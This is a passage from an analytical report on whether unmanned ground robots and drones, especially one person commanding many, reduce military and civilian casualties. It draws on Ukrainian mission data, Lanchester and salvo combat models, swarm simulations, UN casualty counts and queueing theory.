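Taken literally, this would mean that every supply run or evacuation would have killed someone if soldiers had done it instead of a robot. No army could keep making trips that deadly. The ministry's "potentially" could also mean that each mission kept at least one soldier out of danger. Many missions probably did, and some kept a whole group from having to make the trip. But others replaced aerial drones, carried additional cargo or went where nobody would have gone, and the ministry does not say how many missions fell into these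 groups.

Estimates of how many soldiers the robots have replaced have a similar problem. Zinkevych says robots took over up to 80% of supply tasks and 90% of evacuations in an offensive near Lyman in September and October 2026. 24 Kanal adds that machines in effect replaced about 6,000 infantry, without explaining the calculation. Even if the number is right, it is not an estimate of lives saved, because many of those soldiers might have come through the offensive unharmed. If 5% of them would have become casualties, the robots prevented 300 casualties, minus any among their own crews.

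Like flying drones, ground robots need people near the front to load them, change their batteries and recover them when they get stuck. An operator can sit further back, but both armies target drone crews because killing a trained crew can put many machines out of use. Radio signals, antennas and regular traffic to a shelter can reveal a crew's position. An army that uses more robots also needs more operators, technicians and planners, according to *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* from the Transatlantic Dialogue Center, a Ukrainian think tank.

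The ministry's mission totals don't include casualty figures for these crews, so c in the formula remains unknown. It would have to be quite high to cancel the benefit on the most dangerous routes. If each robot mission replaces four soldiers' trips with a 2% casualty risk each, the robot's crew would have to suffer 8 casualties per 100 missions to cancel the benefit. On a quiet route, where each mission replaces two trips with a 0.1% risk each, 2 casualties per 1,000 missions would cancel it.

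Ground robots have probably reduced Ukraine's losses for a given amount of supply and evacuation work. Soldiers in the open near the front face great danger, and the robots' operators usually work further back. The size of the reduction is unknown, because officials count missions and tons of cargo, and nobody has published a comparison of casualties in similar units with and without robots.

One-to-many command might add less to this protection than one would expect from the number of robots. According to the Lowy Institute, a Ukrainian unit's supply robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move. That is almost five hours per trip, so software that freed the operator for most of that time would save a lot of labour. But the operator is usually among the people furthest from the enemy. If one person took over five robots like the one at the junction, four operators could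 leave their shelter 10 kilometres back, but the crew 4 kilometres from the front would still have to service five robots every two days.

The gain would be larger if a shortage of operators were keeping the army from replacing more infantry with robots. That may be true in some units, but Reuters reported in September 2026 that Ukraine did not yet have enough ground robots to send them out in swarms. Where robots, batteries or mechanics are scarcer than operators, one-to-many command alone would take few additional soldiers off the dangerous routes.

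## What do combat models and simulations predict?

Analysts can rerun a simulated battle with a different command arrangement, but they have to supply the numbers that determine who gets hit. Most published models cover unmanned systems in general, or firepower of any kind, and hardly any vary how many machines each person commands.

### Lanchester's equations

In 1914, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described battle with a pair of equations that analysts still use and adapt. Suppose x soldiers face y enemies, and every soldier can always see someone to shoot at. Each side then loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still fighting:

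dx/dt = −by

dy/dt = −ax

The constant a is the number of enemies each soldier on the first side puts out of action per hour, and b is the corresponding rate for the second side. The numbers of soldiers on the two sides, x and y, shrink as the battle goes on, but ax² − by² stays the same, because its rate of change is 2ax(−by) − 2by(−ax) = 0. We can therefore calculate the losses without knowing how long the battle lasts.

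If each side has 100 soldiers and new equipment makes the first side twice as effective (a = 2, b = 1), the constant quantity is 2 × 100² − 100² = 10,000. If the fight continues until the enemy has nobody left, the first side has x soldiers left, where 2x² = 10,000, so x is about 71. The first side has lost about 29 soldiers and the enemy 100.

Real units usually give up earlier. If the enemy withdraws after losing 30 of its 100 soldiers, then 2x² − 70² = 10,000, where x is the number of soldiers the first side has left. That makes x about 86, so the first side has lost about 14.

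| Effectiveness (first side : enemy) | Losses if the fight runs to the end | Losses if a side withdraws after losing 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 100 and 100 | 30 and 30 |
| 2 : 1 | 29 and 100 | 14 and 30 |
| 4 : 1 | 13 and 100 | 7 and 30 |
| 2 : 2 | 100 and 100 | 30 and 30 |

When only one side improves and the loser withdraws, the two sides' combined losses fall from 60 to 44, and then to 37. When the enemy gets the same equipment, each side loses 30 soldiers again, in half the time. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calls this kind of race the "Red Queen effect", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

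The equations have no term for command, but they can represent the choice an army faces when software lets each operator handle five drones. Suppose 100 operators, each with one drone, face 100 equally effective enemies who shoot at the operators. If the army keeps all 100 operators and gives each five drones, a rises to 5, and the army loses about 5 operators before the enemy withdraws. If it keeps 100 drones and leaves only 20 operators in the battle, the constant quantity is 5 × 20² − 100² = −8,000. The army would lose all 20 if they fought on, and 89 enemies would remain. This happens because each operator lost takes five drones out of the fight, and the enemy's fire falls on fewer people.

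That result depends on the enemy finding 20 operators as easily as 100. If both sides have to search for their targets, each side's losses also depend on how many people it has, and the constant quantity becomes ax − by. The 20 operators are then an even match for the 100 enemies, and lose 6 people while the enemy loses 30.

*Aggregate combat modeling using high-resolution simulation* (Das, Sati and Gupta, 2026) gives a formula for the cases in between. If the enemy can see and aim at any given soldier with probability P, the chance that at least one of x soldiers is available as a target is 1 − (1 − P)^x. When P is 10%, that chance is almost 100% for 100 operators and 88% for 20, so withdrawing 80 of the 100 reduces the initial rate of losses by only 12%. When P is 1%, the chance drops from 63% to 18%, and the initial rate of losses falls by about 71%. Using a smaller crew therefore reduces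 this rate more when its members are better hidden.

### Drones that arrive together

Lanchester assumed a steady stream of fire in which each shot does a little damage. Davis argues that drones are more like missiles, which arrive in salvos, do concentrated damage and can be intercepted. He uses the equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval researcher, for such weapons. In these equations, losses depend on how many missiles get past the defences. Davis thinks Lanchester's equations still apply at close quarters, once a force has suppressed the enemy's drones.

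Suppose ten vehicles can each shoot down two drones during one attack. If ten operators send one drone each, none get through, because the vehicles can shoot down 20. If software lets each operator send three at once, 30 drones arrive and 10 get through. If one hit is enough to destroy a vehicle, those 10 can destroy the whole group.

In this model, having one person command many drones can change the outcome abruptly, even if each drone is no better than before. A side that strikes first may lose nobody, because the enemy has nothing left to strike back with. But when both sides can launch such attacks, whichever side finds the other first may use the same software to destroy it.

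### Drone swarms with a Marine company

One of the few casualty estimates for drone swarms comes from *Employment of Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Drone Swarms to Enhance Ground Combat* (Gulosh, 2018), a master's thesis by a US Marine Corps major. Gulosh simulated about 30,000 missions in which a Marine company clears farmland and a village in southern Afghanistan. Four squads of five enemy fighters and two bomb teams defend the area. The drones are unarmed and look for enemy fighters so that the Marines can hit them with mortars and artillery before the infantry gets close.

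Gulosh compared two swarm designs with a baseline company that had one Raven, a small hand-launched reconnaissance drone. In the "emergent" swarm, the drones travel as one flock and react to one another. The "hierarchical" swarm splits into two groups, one for the farmland and one for the village. Both designs combine cheap "seekers", which spot possible targets, with "verification" drones, whose better cameras let the human team see whether a target is an enemy.

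In the swarm missions, Gulosh varied the number of drones of each type and the spacing between them. He also varied how quickly the seekers detected people, how reliably the verification drones identified them, and how long the human team took to pass on a target.

Across all these settings, the company suffered an average of 31.1 casualties with the emergent swarm and 25.6 with the hierarchical one. Gulosh gives an average of 28.5 for the single Raven, but his confidence interval runs from 27.5 to 27.7, so the average was probably about 27.6. If so, the hierarchical swarm reduced casualties by about 7% compared with the single Raven, while the emergent swarm increased them by about 13%.

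The thesis is better known for its claim of "up to 50% fewer U.S. casualties", which applies only to the best configuration of the hierarchical swarm. This configuration has two groups of six drones, seekers that average less than 137 seconds between detections, and a team that passes on targets in less than 173 seconds. The size of the swarm and the faster seekers reduce casualties to 18.9, and the faster team prevents another three or four, leaving about 15, a little more than half the Raven's average.

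This also compares the best swarm with an average Raven. With a slow patrol and a better sensor, the company with the Raven had about 25.5 casualties, so the best swarm's 15 is about 40% lower. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because Gulosh varied the Marines' walking speed and marksmanship in the Raven missions but not in the swarm missions. The configuration with the best result out of many also tends to have been partly lucky.

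Gulosh assumed that a team of six Marines, rather than one person, would run the swarm: a central planner, an assistant, two people who work out target locations and two who launch and recover the drones. The simulation represents most of their work as a single delay of 30 to 300 seconds. With the emergent swarm, each extra 20 seconds of delay added about one casualty.

The simulated delay doesn't grow with the number of drones, so a larger swarm never overloads the team. Fan-out research suggests that a real team would fall behind as the swarm grew. If three reports arrive together and each takes 30 seconds to check, the average report waits an extra 30 seconds. At the emergent swarm's casualty rate, that wait would add one or two casualties, while the hierarchical swarm prevented only two on average.

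The model also favours the drones by assuming that nobody shoots at them, they launch instantly, and replacements arrive without a gap. Each can fly for only 45 minutes of the two-and-a-half-hour battle, so keeping 12 in the air throughout takes 48. Gulosh did not vary jamming. He also had the enemy fighters fight to the death, which he admits is unlikely. If they had fled from the shelling, both sides might have had fewer casualties.

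Marines using either swarm hit about twice as many enemy fighters with mortars and artillery as Marines using the Raven, but only the hierarchical swarm reduced Marine casualties. Gulosh could not fully explain the difference, though he thinks the hierarchical swarm may have helped because it covered both of the company's routes. The simulation included civilians in the village only to make the enemy harder to identify, and Gulosh did not count how many of them the shelling killed or injured.

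### Forty soldiers, forty robots

*AI & Robots Crush Foes In Army Wargame* (Breaking Defense, 2019) describes a US Army wargame in which Captain Philip Belanger and four subordinates led a simulated platoon of 40 soldiers and about 40 drones and ground robots against about 120 defenders. They won repeatedly without losing a soldier. Each player had about eight machines. The players told the machines which area to go to, and software worked out the route.

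The article puts the gain in combat power at about tenfold. In Lanchester's equations, 40 soldiers who are each ten times as effective as their enemies would beat 120 defenders but lose 27 of their own (10 × 40² − 120² = 1,600, which leaves about 13 survivors). The simulated platoon probably did so much better because its machines could find and attack the enemy from 5,000 metres instead of 500, which gave the defenders little chance to shoot at people.

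But the software meant to combine the reports from all the machines into a single picture of the battle did not exist, so people read the sensor data and sent the players summaries by text message. No real platoon had such help. The wargame therefore provides little evidence about what happens when software misinterprets a scene or sends a commander too many reports.

The defenders could not shoot down the drones either, though they adapted in other ways. In an early attack, the drones flew ahead of the slower ground robots and had to wait for them. The defenders noticed the drones and used the time to prepare, and the attackers won less decisively. Breaking Defense describes only one comparison, with a platoon that had no robots, so the result doesn't show what the command software contributed.

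### Jamming and shared links

No known simulation from 2025 or 2026 fills that gap by both varying the number of machines per commander and counting human casualties. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) comes close to varying the number of machines. It has one operator send one to five drones to look for incidents such as house fires, but it measures how long the mission takes. Hunt and colleagues varied the number of drones a person had to watch, and measured accuracy and workload.

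Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, simulated battles between two swarms, varying the number of drones on each side and the range and firing rate of their weapons. They found sharp thresholds between success and failure, much as Hughes's equations suggest. But the drones follow fixed rules, with no human commander who could get tired, hesitate or lose contact. The simulated losses are also all drones, not people.

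These omissions matter because changing a few assumptions can reverse a result. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) estimates the chance that a small attack drone disables an armoured vehicle. The chance is 50% if the enemy has no defences against drones, but 19% if it has jamming, weapons that shoot down drones and protective screens on its vehicles. Disabling 450 vehicles would take about 900 drones in the first case and about 2,400 in the second.

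The percentages are estimates from interviews, combat footage and public reports. Even 19% may be too high for the best-protected targets. According to Ukrainian special operators' data cited in the same article, disabling a heavily modified Russian vehicle takes 10 to 15 drones on average, a success rate of 7% to 10% per drone.

In Lanchester's equations, the drop from 50% to 19% would reduce the first side's effectiveness from 2 to 0.76 if its doubled effectiveness came entirely from drones. The first side would then have to withdraw after losing 30 soldiers, while the enemy lost 22. Without the defences, the first side would have lost 14 soldiers and the enemy 30.

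Jamming can do more damage when several drones depend on one commander. Suppose one person sends five drones, each with a 19% chance of success. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.81⁵, or 65%. Now suppose that in 62% of attacks, jamming cuts the commander's link to all five and they all fail, and that otherwise each has a 50% chance of success. The average drone still succeeds 19% of the time, but the chance that at least one does is 0.38 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 37%. A simulation that treats the drones as independent would therefore overestimate the reliability of one-to-many command. Drones that can finish the attack without a link would be less vulnerable, but they would have to do so without a person's last-moment approval.

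The defences in the lethality model also stay the same throughout a campaign. In a real war, the enemy would learn which frequencies to jam, and the drones' users would switch to others. An army could test how much this matters by running a wargame in which the enemy team's only job is to defeat the drones, and letting that team change its tactics between rounds.

### What validation would take

Gulosh warns that the programs in his thesis "cannot be considered validated". Validating a model means comparing it with what it represents, which is difficult for battles. Das and colleagues say that estimating how quickly one type of weapon destroys another is a major problem, because data from real combat are hard to get. They therefore ran a detailed simulation of a tank battle and used its output to set the numbers in a simpler model. If the two agree, the simpler one summarizes the detailed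 one well, but both could still be wrong about real tanks.

Where historical records exist, Lanchester's equations have had mixed success. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) compares them with force records from the Second World War battles of Kursk and Iwo Jima. For German forces in the early phase at Kursk, the equations were off by 7%, and a modified version by less than 0.5%. An error of 7% in the size of a force could still be serious when estimating casualties. In the example where the first side has 86 soldiers left, 7% is about 6 soldiers, almost half of the 14 predicted losses. Matching a past battle is also easier than forecasting the next one, in which the weapons and the enemy's tactics may be different.

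Chance makes it even harder to test a model against a few real battles. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that Lanchester's equations always give the same result from the same starting conditions, while real battles are often unpredictable. Gulosh's simulation does include chance, and when he ran one version of the Raven mission 100 times with the same settings, Marine casualties ranged from about 15 to 40. A real battle with either 20 or 35 casualties would therefore be consistent with the simulation. The Raven and the average hierarchical swarm differ by roughly two casualties. If casualties had a standard deviation of 5, it would take about 100 comparable battles under each command arrangement to reliably detect a difference of that size.

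Armies can check a model's inputs much more easily. They could have the same operators command one, three and ten machines on a test range, with real jamming and people acting as civilians and enemy fighters. Observers would record how often the machines miss someone, how often they mistake a civilian for a fighter, how long each report waits for a decision, and how many communication links fail at once. The developers would put these measurements into the model and then stop adjusting it. They would predict casualties for units whose records they had not used, with one operator per machine and with one commander for several. Then they would compare the predictions with the actual casualties.

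The US Army already has units that could supply some of the measurements. The U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration* reports that the Army chose an infantry company in September 2023 to set up its first platoon combining soldiers and robots. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Army planned to field such platoons by 2027. Their exercises could show how much longer a report waits when one person commands ten machines instead of one, though not how many people would die in a real attack. A simulation like Gulosh's could then use a delay that grows with the size of the swarm.

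## Are civilians safer?

Some supporters of unmanned systems say civilians would be safer if wars were fought with more of them, because an operator who is in no danger can take the time to look twice before attacking. In Ukraine, however, UN investigators have recorded a steep rise in civilian casualties from drones. Most of the evidence on either side concerns drones with at least one operator each, so it bears only indirectly on systems in which one person commands many drones.

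### Time to look, and less to fear

A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car coming fast has a few seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb. Waiting could be fatal, so the soldier may shoot at a family that misunderstood a signal. An operator watching the same car through a drone's camera risks only the drone by waiting, and so can hold fire until the people inside get out.

Drones could protect civilians in other ways too. A large one can circle a house for hours, long enough for its crew to notice children and postpone an attack. A small warhead that hits its target endangers fewer bystanders than a shell that misses by 50 metres. A commander or a court can also use the camera's recording to check what the operator saw.

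Not every drone has all these advantages. A small exploding drone can fly for only minutes, and an operator whose battery is running out has a reason to prefer a doubtful target to none. Operators near the front may fear for their own lives, because both armies hunt drone crews, and those further back may be hurrying to help infantry under fire. A drone's recording is also of little use if investigators never see it.

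Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that autonomous machines could behave more ethically in battle than people do, a view Ferguson cites in *Ghost in the Machine*. A machine has no life to protect, so it need not shoot first when in doubt, and it feels no anger after a friend's death. In 2015, Arkin argued that it was too early to call for a ban on such robots because they could reduce civilian casualties.

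Arkin's evidence was mainly about people, including surveys of American troops in Iraq, some of whom admitted mistreating civilians. The surveys are a good reason to want something better than a frightened or angry soldier, but they don't show that a machine can tell a civilian from a fighter. His argument applies only partly to the drones now in use, because they have human pilots. A pilot at a safe distance has less to fear than a soldier at a checkpoint, but can still be angry, tired or prejudiced.

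Tony Thomas, a former head of US Special Operations Command, made a similar case in 2023. Defense One's *Unmanned Weapons Will Save Innocent Lives in War, Former SOCOM Chief Says* quotes him saying that an unmanned system "doesn't have the fear and then the bias" of a crew in danger. His main example was Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988 after mistaking it for a hostile jet. He said the navy could have let the aircraft come close to an unmanned vessel, since it could replace the vessel if the aircraft turned out to be hostile.

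Thomas also recalled commanders who spent days or weeks deciding whether to take a shot, and said their criterion was "always, without exception, zero collateral damage". That may be true of the operations he took part in, but before the "near certainty" standard, the rule for drone strikes in Pakistan allowed for some civilian deaths. Weeks of deliberation would also protect civilians if a crewed aircraft dropped the bomb. Defense One reports no casualty figures from Thomas, who was then advising the AI company Primer.

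### More people in view

Drones give a better view, which reduces mistakes about any one person, but they also let a force watch many more people. If 1,000 civilians use a road near the front each month and observers on the ground mistake 5% of them for fighters, 50 civilians become possible targets. Drones that reduce the error rate to 1% would lower that number to 10. But if the force then uses drones to watch five such roads, the number returns to 50.

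Civilian casualties also depend on the number of attacks. If an army halves the civilian casualties per attack but attacks three times as often, it causes 50% more civilian casualties overall. According to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025), short-range drones individually do less damage than artillery or missiles, but Danielle Bell, who heads the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, said their "sheer scale and increasing frequency" had made them one of the deadliest weapons in the country.

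Drones make the extra attacks possible because they are cheap. JURIST's *UN humanitarian chief warns increased drone use against civilians threatens Ukraine* (2026) reports that the UN's humanitarian chief said "easily available means to kill are outstripping accountability" while driving the road from Mykolaiv to Kherson, where Russian drones often attack. The problem extends beyond Ukraine. Global Protection Cluster's *Civilian Protection in 2026* (2026), an advocacy note from a network of aid organisations, singles out armed drones as a danger to civilians in several crises.

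Drones can also harm people without hitting them. In Ukraine, fear of drones has kept residents from travelling, working and getting essential goods. Frontliner points out that anyone leaving a dangerous village must cross the area the drones can reach, and that ambulances face the same risk. HRMMU's count leaves out deaths that result from delays in evacuation or medical care.

Ferguson expects wars between machines to be "just as messy for combatants and civilians" as earlier ones. He argues from history and from theories of why states fight, and his essay is a fair warning against assuming that precise weapons make war less messy. HRMMU is the best source on how many civilians drones have hurt.

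### The count in Ukraine

The first long series of casualty counts from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) runs from the full-scale invasion in February 2022 to April 2025. In that time, short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635. Few of these casualties came early in the war. The numbers rose in late 2023 and early 2024, then suddenly doubled in July 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* (2025). April 2025 was the worst month, with 42 killed and 283 injured.

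Every month with full figures since March 2026 has been worse than that. HRMMU's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* updates give the number of casualties from short-range drones for March, May, June and October 2026. The Kyiv Independent (2026) reported HRMMU's figures for April, UN News' *Ukraine: Civilian casualties hit highest level since March 2022* (2026) those for July, and EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026) those for September.

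| Month in 2026 | Killed by short-range drones | Injured by short-range drones | Share of all civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 66 | 369 | 31% |
| April | 80 | 481 | 34% |
| May | 64 | 539 | 30% |
| June | 89 | 588 | 30% |
| July | 111 | 710 | 27% |
| August | not found | not found | 30% |
| September | 87 | 475 | 23% |
| October | 68 | 380 | 19% |

For August, only the share of civilian casualties caused by short-range drones is available, from a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Weapons of all kinds killed 372 civilians and injured 2,349 that month, so the share implies about 820 casualties from short-range drones. HRMMU usually raises these first counts a little as it verifies more cases.

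Civilian casualties from short-range drones set a new record each month from April to July. By July they had roughly doubled from the 64 killed and 337 injured the previous July, according to UNN. All weapons together killed 437 civilians and injured 2,610 in July, the highest monthly total since March 2022.

Weapons of all kinds killed 2,957 civilians and injured 17,218 in Ukraine between January and October 2026. The Insider's *2026 is already the deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians* (2026) gives 2,526 killed and 12,162 injured for all of 2025. October is the latest month available because, as Vivdych (2026) reported in *Three days of daylight drones* on 4 December 2026, HRMMU had not yet counted November or December.

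Short-range drones killed 418 civilians and injured 2,437 in the first six months of 2026, compared with 218 and 1,511 a year earlier (Farge, 2026, *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks*). These totals include January and February, which are missing from the table. Adding the later months, with 820 for August, brings the ten-month total to about 5,500 casualties, or 550 a month, compared with an average of 80 a month up to April 2025.

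Drones could spare civilians even as the casualties they cause rise, if they replaced shelling that would have hurt more people. That doesn't seem to have happened across the country as a whole. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, civilian casualties from short-range drones rose by 65%, and those from all other weapons rose by 27%. But many of the casualties from other weapons came from long-range strikes on cities, which short-range drones could not have replaced.

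Near the front, drones may well have replaced some artillery fire. In June, artillery and rocket launchers killed 27 civilians and injured 171, less than a third of the toll from short-range drones. We can't tell whether this change helped civilians without knowing how much shelling the two armies would have done without the drones, and how many people still lived within range.

The fall in casualties in September and October does not show that the drones became better at avoiding civilians. They had the same cameras as before, but in October a local ceasefire around Oleshky temporarily stopped attacks in part of the Kherson region. HRMMU thinks this may partly explain the lower casualties there. While the ceasefire lasted, HRMMU recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the region, though mines continued to cause some.

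### Casualties on each side of the front

Only HRMMU's figures up to April 2025 divide short-range drone casualties by side. Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory killed 334 people and injured 2,353, or 89% of the casualties, according to Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas*. The other 61 deaths and 282 injuries occurred in Russian-occupied territory, where some attacks hit public transport and clearly marked ambulances.

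The published figures for 2026 divide casualties from all weapons by territory, not by attacker. In March, 97% of the casualties were in government-held areas (Good Morning America, 2026). Occupied territory had 64 of the 2,037 casualties in May (3%), 75 of 3,047 in July (2.5%) and 30 of 2,353 in October (1.3%).

These numbers don't measure how careful each army is, because HRMMU has no access to the occupied areas. Russian officials reported at least 90 people killed and 306 injured there in October, though these figures are largely unverified. If all of them were civilians hurt by Ukrainian attacks, the occupied areas would have had about 15% of the casualties, more than ten times the verified share.

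A single attack can also greatly change such small numbers. In May, one or more weapons struck an educational complex in occupied Starobilsk and killed 21 civilians, according to UN News' *Ukraine civilian casualty toll in May highest in four years* (2026). Those deaths alone made up a third of the month's verified casualties in occupied territory, without counting the people injured at the complex.

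Officials reported 250 civilians killed and 1,596 injured inside Russia in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. HRMMU collects these reports but can't regularly verify them. Even with complete counts for both sides, a comparison would have to account for how many drones each army flies and how many civilians live within their range.

### Operators who aim at civilians

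Precision protects civilians only if the person aiming wants to spare them. An artillery crew trying to hit one moving car might fire dozens of shells and miss, whereas a drone operator can follow the car round a corner and steer the drone into it. The clear picture and accurate weapon also make it easier to kill civilians if the operator intends to.

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) found in 2025 that some drone operators appeared to have intentionally attacked civilians, medical staff and medical vehicles, which would be a war crime. Although most short-range drones send their operators live video, HRMMU concluded from the high number of civilian casualties that soldiers were using the drones in ways that violated the law of war, which requires them to distinguish civilians from fighters and take precautions to avoid harming civilians.

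In October 2025, a UN Commission of Inquiry found that Russian military units had deliberately targeted civilians with short-range drones along more than 300 kilometres of the right bank of the Dnipro, in the Dnipropetrovsk, Kherson and Mykolaiv regions. EconoTimes reports that the Commission found the campaign amounted to crimes against humanity, including murder and forcible transfer (driving people from their homes). Farge notes that both Russia and Ukraine deny targeting civilians.

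The attacks continued in 2026. In April, the *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) by ACLED, which tracks political violence, described Russian drone attacks on civilian targets in the Nikopol district as reaching "a new level of lethality". In May, short-range drones caused 6 of the 14 civilian deaths and 132 of the 221 injuries in the city of Kherson. *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, reports that many people who have fled the front told the mission they had felt "hunted" while shopping, cycling or walking their dogs.

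The number of casualties caused deliberately is unknown. The Commission's findings cover only one campaign in three regions, and HRMMU's updates don't divide drone casualties into mistakes and intentional attacks. Video can show that an operator followed a cyclist for a minute before striking, but it may not show whether the operator believed the cyclist was a soldier.

If most of the victims died by mistake, better cameras, better training or software that recognises civilians could save many of them. If operators killed them deliberately, the same software could help operators find more civilians to attack. A manufacturer could build a drone that blocks attacks on ambulances, but an army that wants to attack ambulances would not buy it, or would remove the restriction.

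### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

Ukraine's figures don't show whether a drone is more dangerous to civilians than another weapon on the same mission. A 2013 study by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, came closer to making that comparison. He used classified military records of air operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. According to the unclassified summary, an engagement by a drone was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as one by a crewed aircraft.

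This was surprising because American officials often presented drones as the more careful choice. Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who then led a group that campaigns for civilians in war, suggested that a lack of training was one reason. Drone crews and the analysts who worked with them had received little instruction in avoiding harm to civilians, and the military's demand for more drone flights left crews less time to train.

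The public part of the study leaves out the numbers needed to judge it. A tenfold difference could mean that 1% of drone engagements and 0.1% of other engagements hurt civilians, or 10% and 1%. The lower rates would be a much smaller problem, and in a single year the difference between them might rest on a handful of incidents. Drones may also have flown more missions in villages, which would have raised their rate of civilian harm even if their crews were equally careful. Outside researchers can't test this while the strike records remain secret.

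Lewis did not turn against the technology. Ferguson lists, alongside Arkin's work, a 2020 article in which Lewis asked whether weapons with AI could reduce collateral damage. This is consistent with poor training being the cause, since an army can change how it trains its crews. Drones carried out the strikes in Pakistan both before and after the "near certainty" rule, so the large fall in civilian deaths per strike around that time also suggests that a drone's record depends heavily on how people use it.

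The Afghan comparison uses records that are more than 15 years old and covers large aircraft whose crews and analysts communicated with each other. We can't use it to judge how a small exploding drone in Ukraine compares with a mortar. It does show that a drone's longer view and its crew's safety don't guarantee fewer civilian casualties.

### From one pilot to one commander

HRMMU's short-range drone figures mostly concern drones whose operators control one at a time. Many are first-person-view drones, which operators steer by live video towards a target that is often moving. This usually takes an operator's full attention. A few of the casualties may have come from drones commanded several at a time by one person, but the figures don't identify them.

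An army that deliberately attacks civilians with one drone per pilot has no obvious reason to stop when each pilot can command five. If its main constraint is a shortage of pilots, having each one command several drones would let it attack more often.

For an army that tries to obey the law, the effect on civilians depends on whether giving one person command of several drones leads to more or fewer mistakes. In the example of the five roads, five operators, each with one drone, mistake 1% of 5,000 civilians for fighters, which puts 50 civilians at risk. If one commander takes over all five drones and divided attention raises the error rate to 3%, 150 civilians are at risk. If software flies the drones and the commander uses the free time to look more closely, the error rate might instead drop to 0.5%, which would put 25 civilians at risk.

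It would be harder to keep civilians safe if all five operators stayed and each controlled five drones. They would watch 25 roads and 25,000 civilians, so to put no more than 50 civilians at risk, they would have to reduce the error rate to 0.2%, a fifth of what it was with one drone each. Fan-out research gives no reason to expect that, since operators with several machines tend to notice problems late. But no known experiment has measured how often operators mistake civilians for fighters as the number of machines grows. The exercise at Fort Campbell used printed tags to distinguish civilians from fighters.

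Deliberate attacks on civilians raise a different problem, because fewer people would know about them if one person commanded the systems. When five pilots receive an unlawful order, any of them may refuse it or report it later. If each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With a single commander, it is 10%. Mission logs that record who approved each attack and how long that person looked at the target beforehand could partly replace the lost witnesses, if the army keeps the logs and lets investigators read them.

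## Does faster engagement save lives or cost them?

Tempo is the rate at which a force finds, chooses and attacks targets. Whether a higher tempo saves lives depends mostly on how much harm waiting would do, which may be a great deal if a missile is on its way and almost none if the target is an empty warehouse. A commander who takes on more drones has more decisions to make and, unless software or another person handles some of them, must delay decisions or give each one less thought. The best-documented cases come from air defence crews and from headquarters that choose targets. None involves one person commanding several unmanned systems, though that person would face similar pressure.

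### Seconds to stop a missile

An attack drone flying at 40 metres per second takes 50 seconds to reach a crew that spots it 2 kilometres away, so a crew that needs a minute to decide can't stop it. Ballistic missiles are much faster. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist whose work on the US Army's Patriot air defence system goes back more than 35 years, writes that shooting down a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part directly. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

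Automatic fire probably saved lives during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles killed anyone or did any damage.

Shooting down a missile or a drone kills no crew, so the main danger of a quick decision is that the object is really an aircraft with people aboard. Let p be the probability that an unidentified object is an enemy missile, M the number of people it would kill if it is one and the crew holds fire, and F the number who would die if the crew shoots down a friendly aircraft. On average, firing costs fewer lives when:

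p × M > (1 − p) × F

If a missile would kill 20 people and the aircraft carries two, the crew should fire whenever p is above 2/22, or about 9%.

The same calculation gives a very different answer for most planned attacks on people. Suppose an army suspects that a man in a house is a fighter. If he is, waiting an hour to check would let him kill 0.01 people on average. If he isn't, an immediate strike would kill four civilians. The army should strike at once only if it is more than 99.7% sure he is a fighter. Soldiers under fire from the house are in a situation more like the missile crew's, because each minute of waiting could kill one of them.

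A higher tempo might also save lives by ending a war sooner, but only some deaths depend on how long a war lasts. Suppose a campaign takes 2,000 attacks, and each kills one civilian on average. At 100 attacks a day it lasts 20 days, and at 200 a day it lasts 10, but the attacks kill 2,000 civilians either way. If enemy rockets also kill five people a day until the campaign ends, the higher tempo saves 50 lives. A rise of only 2.5% in civilian deaths per attack would cancel that gain.

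### When requests pile up

Suppose one commander has to approve every attack by a group of drones. Requests arrive at random, and the commander takes 30 seconds on average to review each one. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the mean time from a request to the decision:

mean time = 30/(1 − ρ) seconds

Here ρ (rho) is the share of time the commander is busy. At 60 requests an hour, reviews take up 1,800 of the hour's 3,600 seconds, so ρ is 0.5 and the mean time to a decision is 60 seconds. At 108 requests an hour, ρ is 0.9 and the mean time is 300 seconds. An 80% rise in requests therefore makes the mean time five times as long.

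| Requests an hour | Share of time busy (ρ) | Mean time to a decision | Decisions that take over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10% | 33 seconds | 17% |
| 60 | 50% | 60 seconds | 37% |
| 90 | 75% | 120 seconds | 61% |
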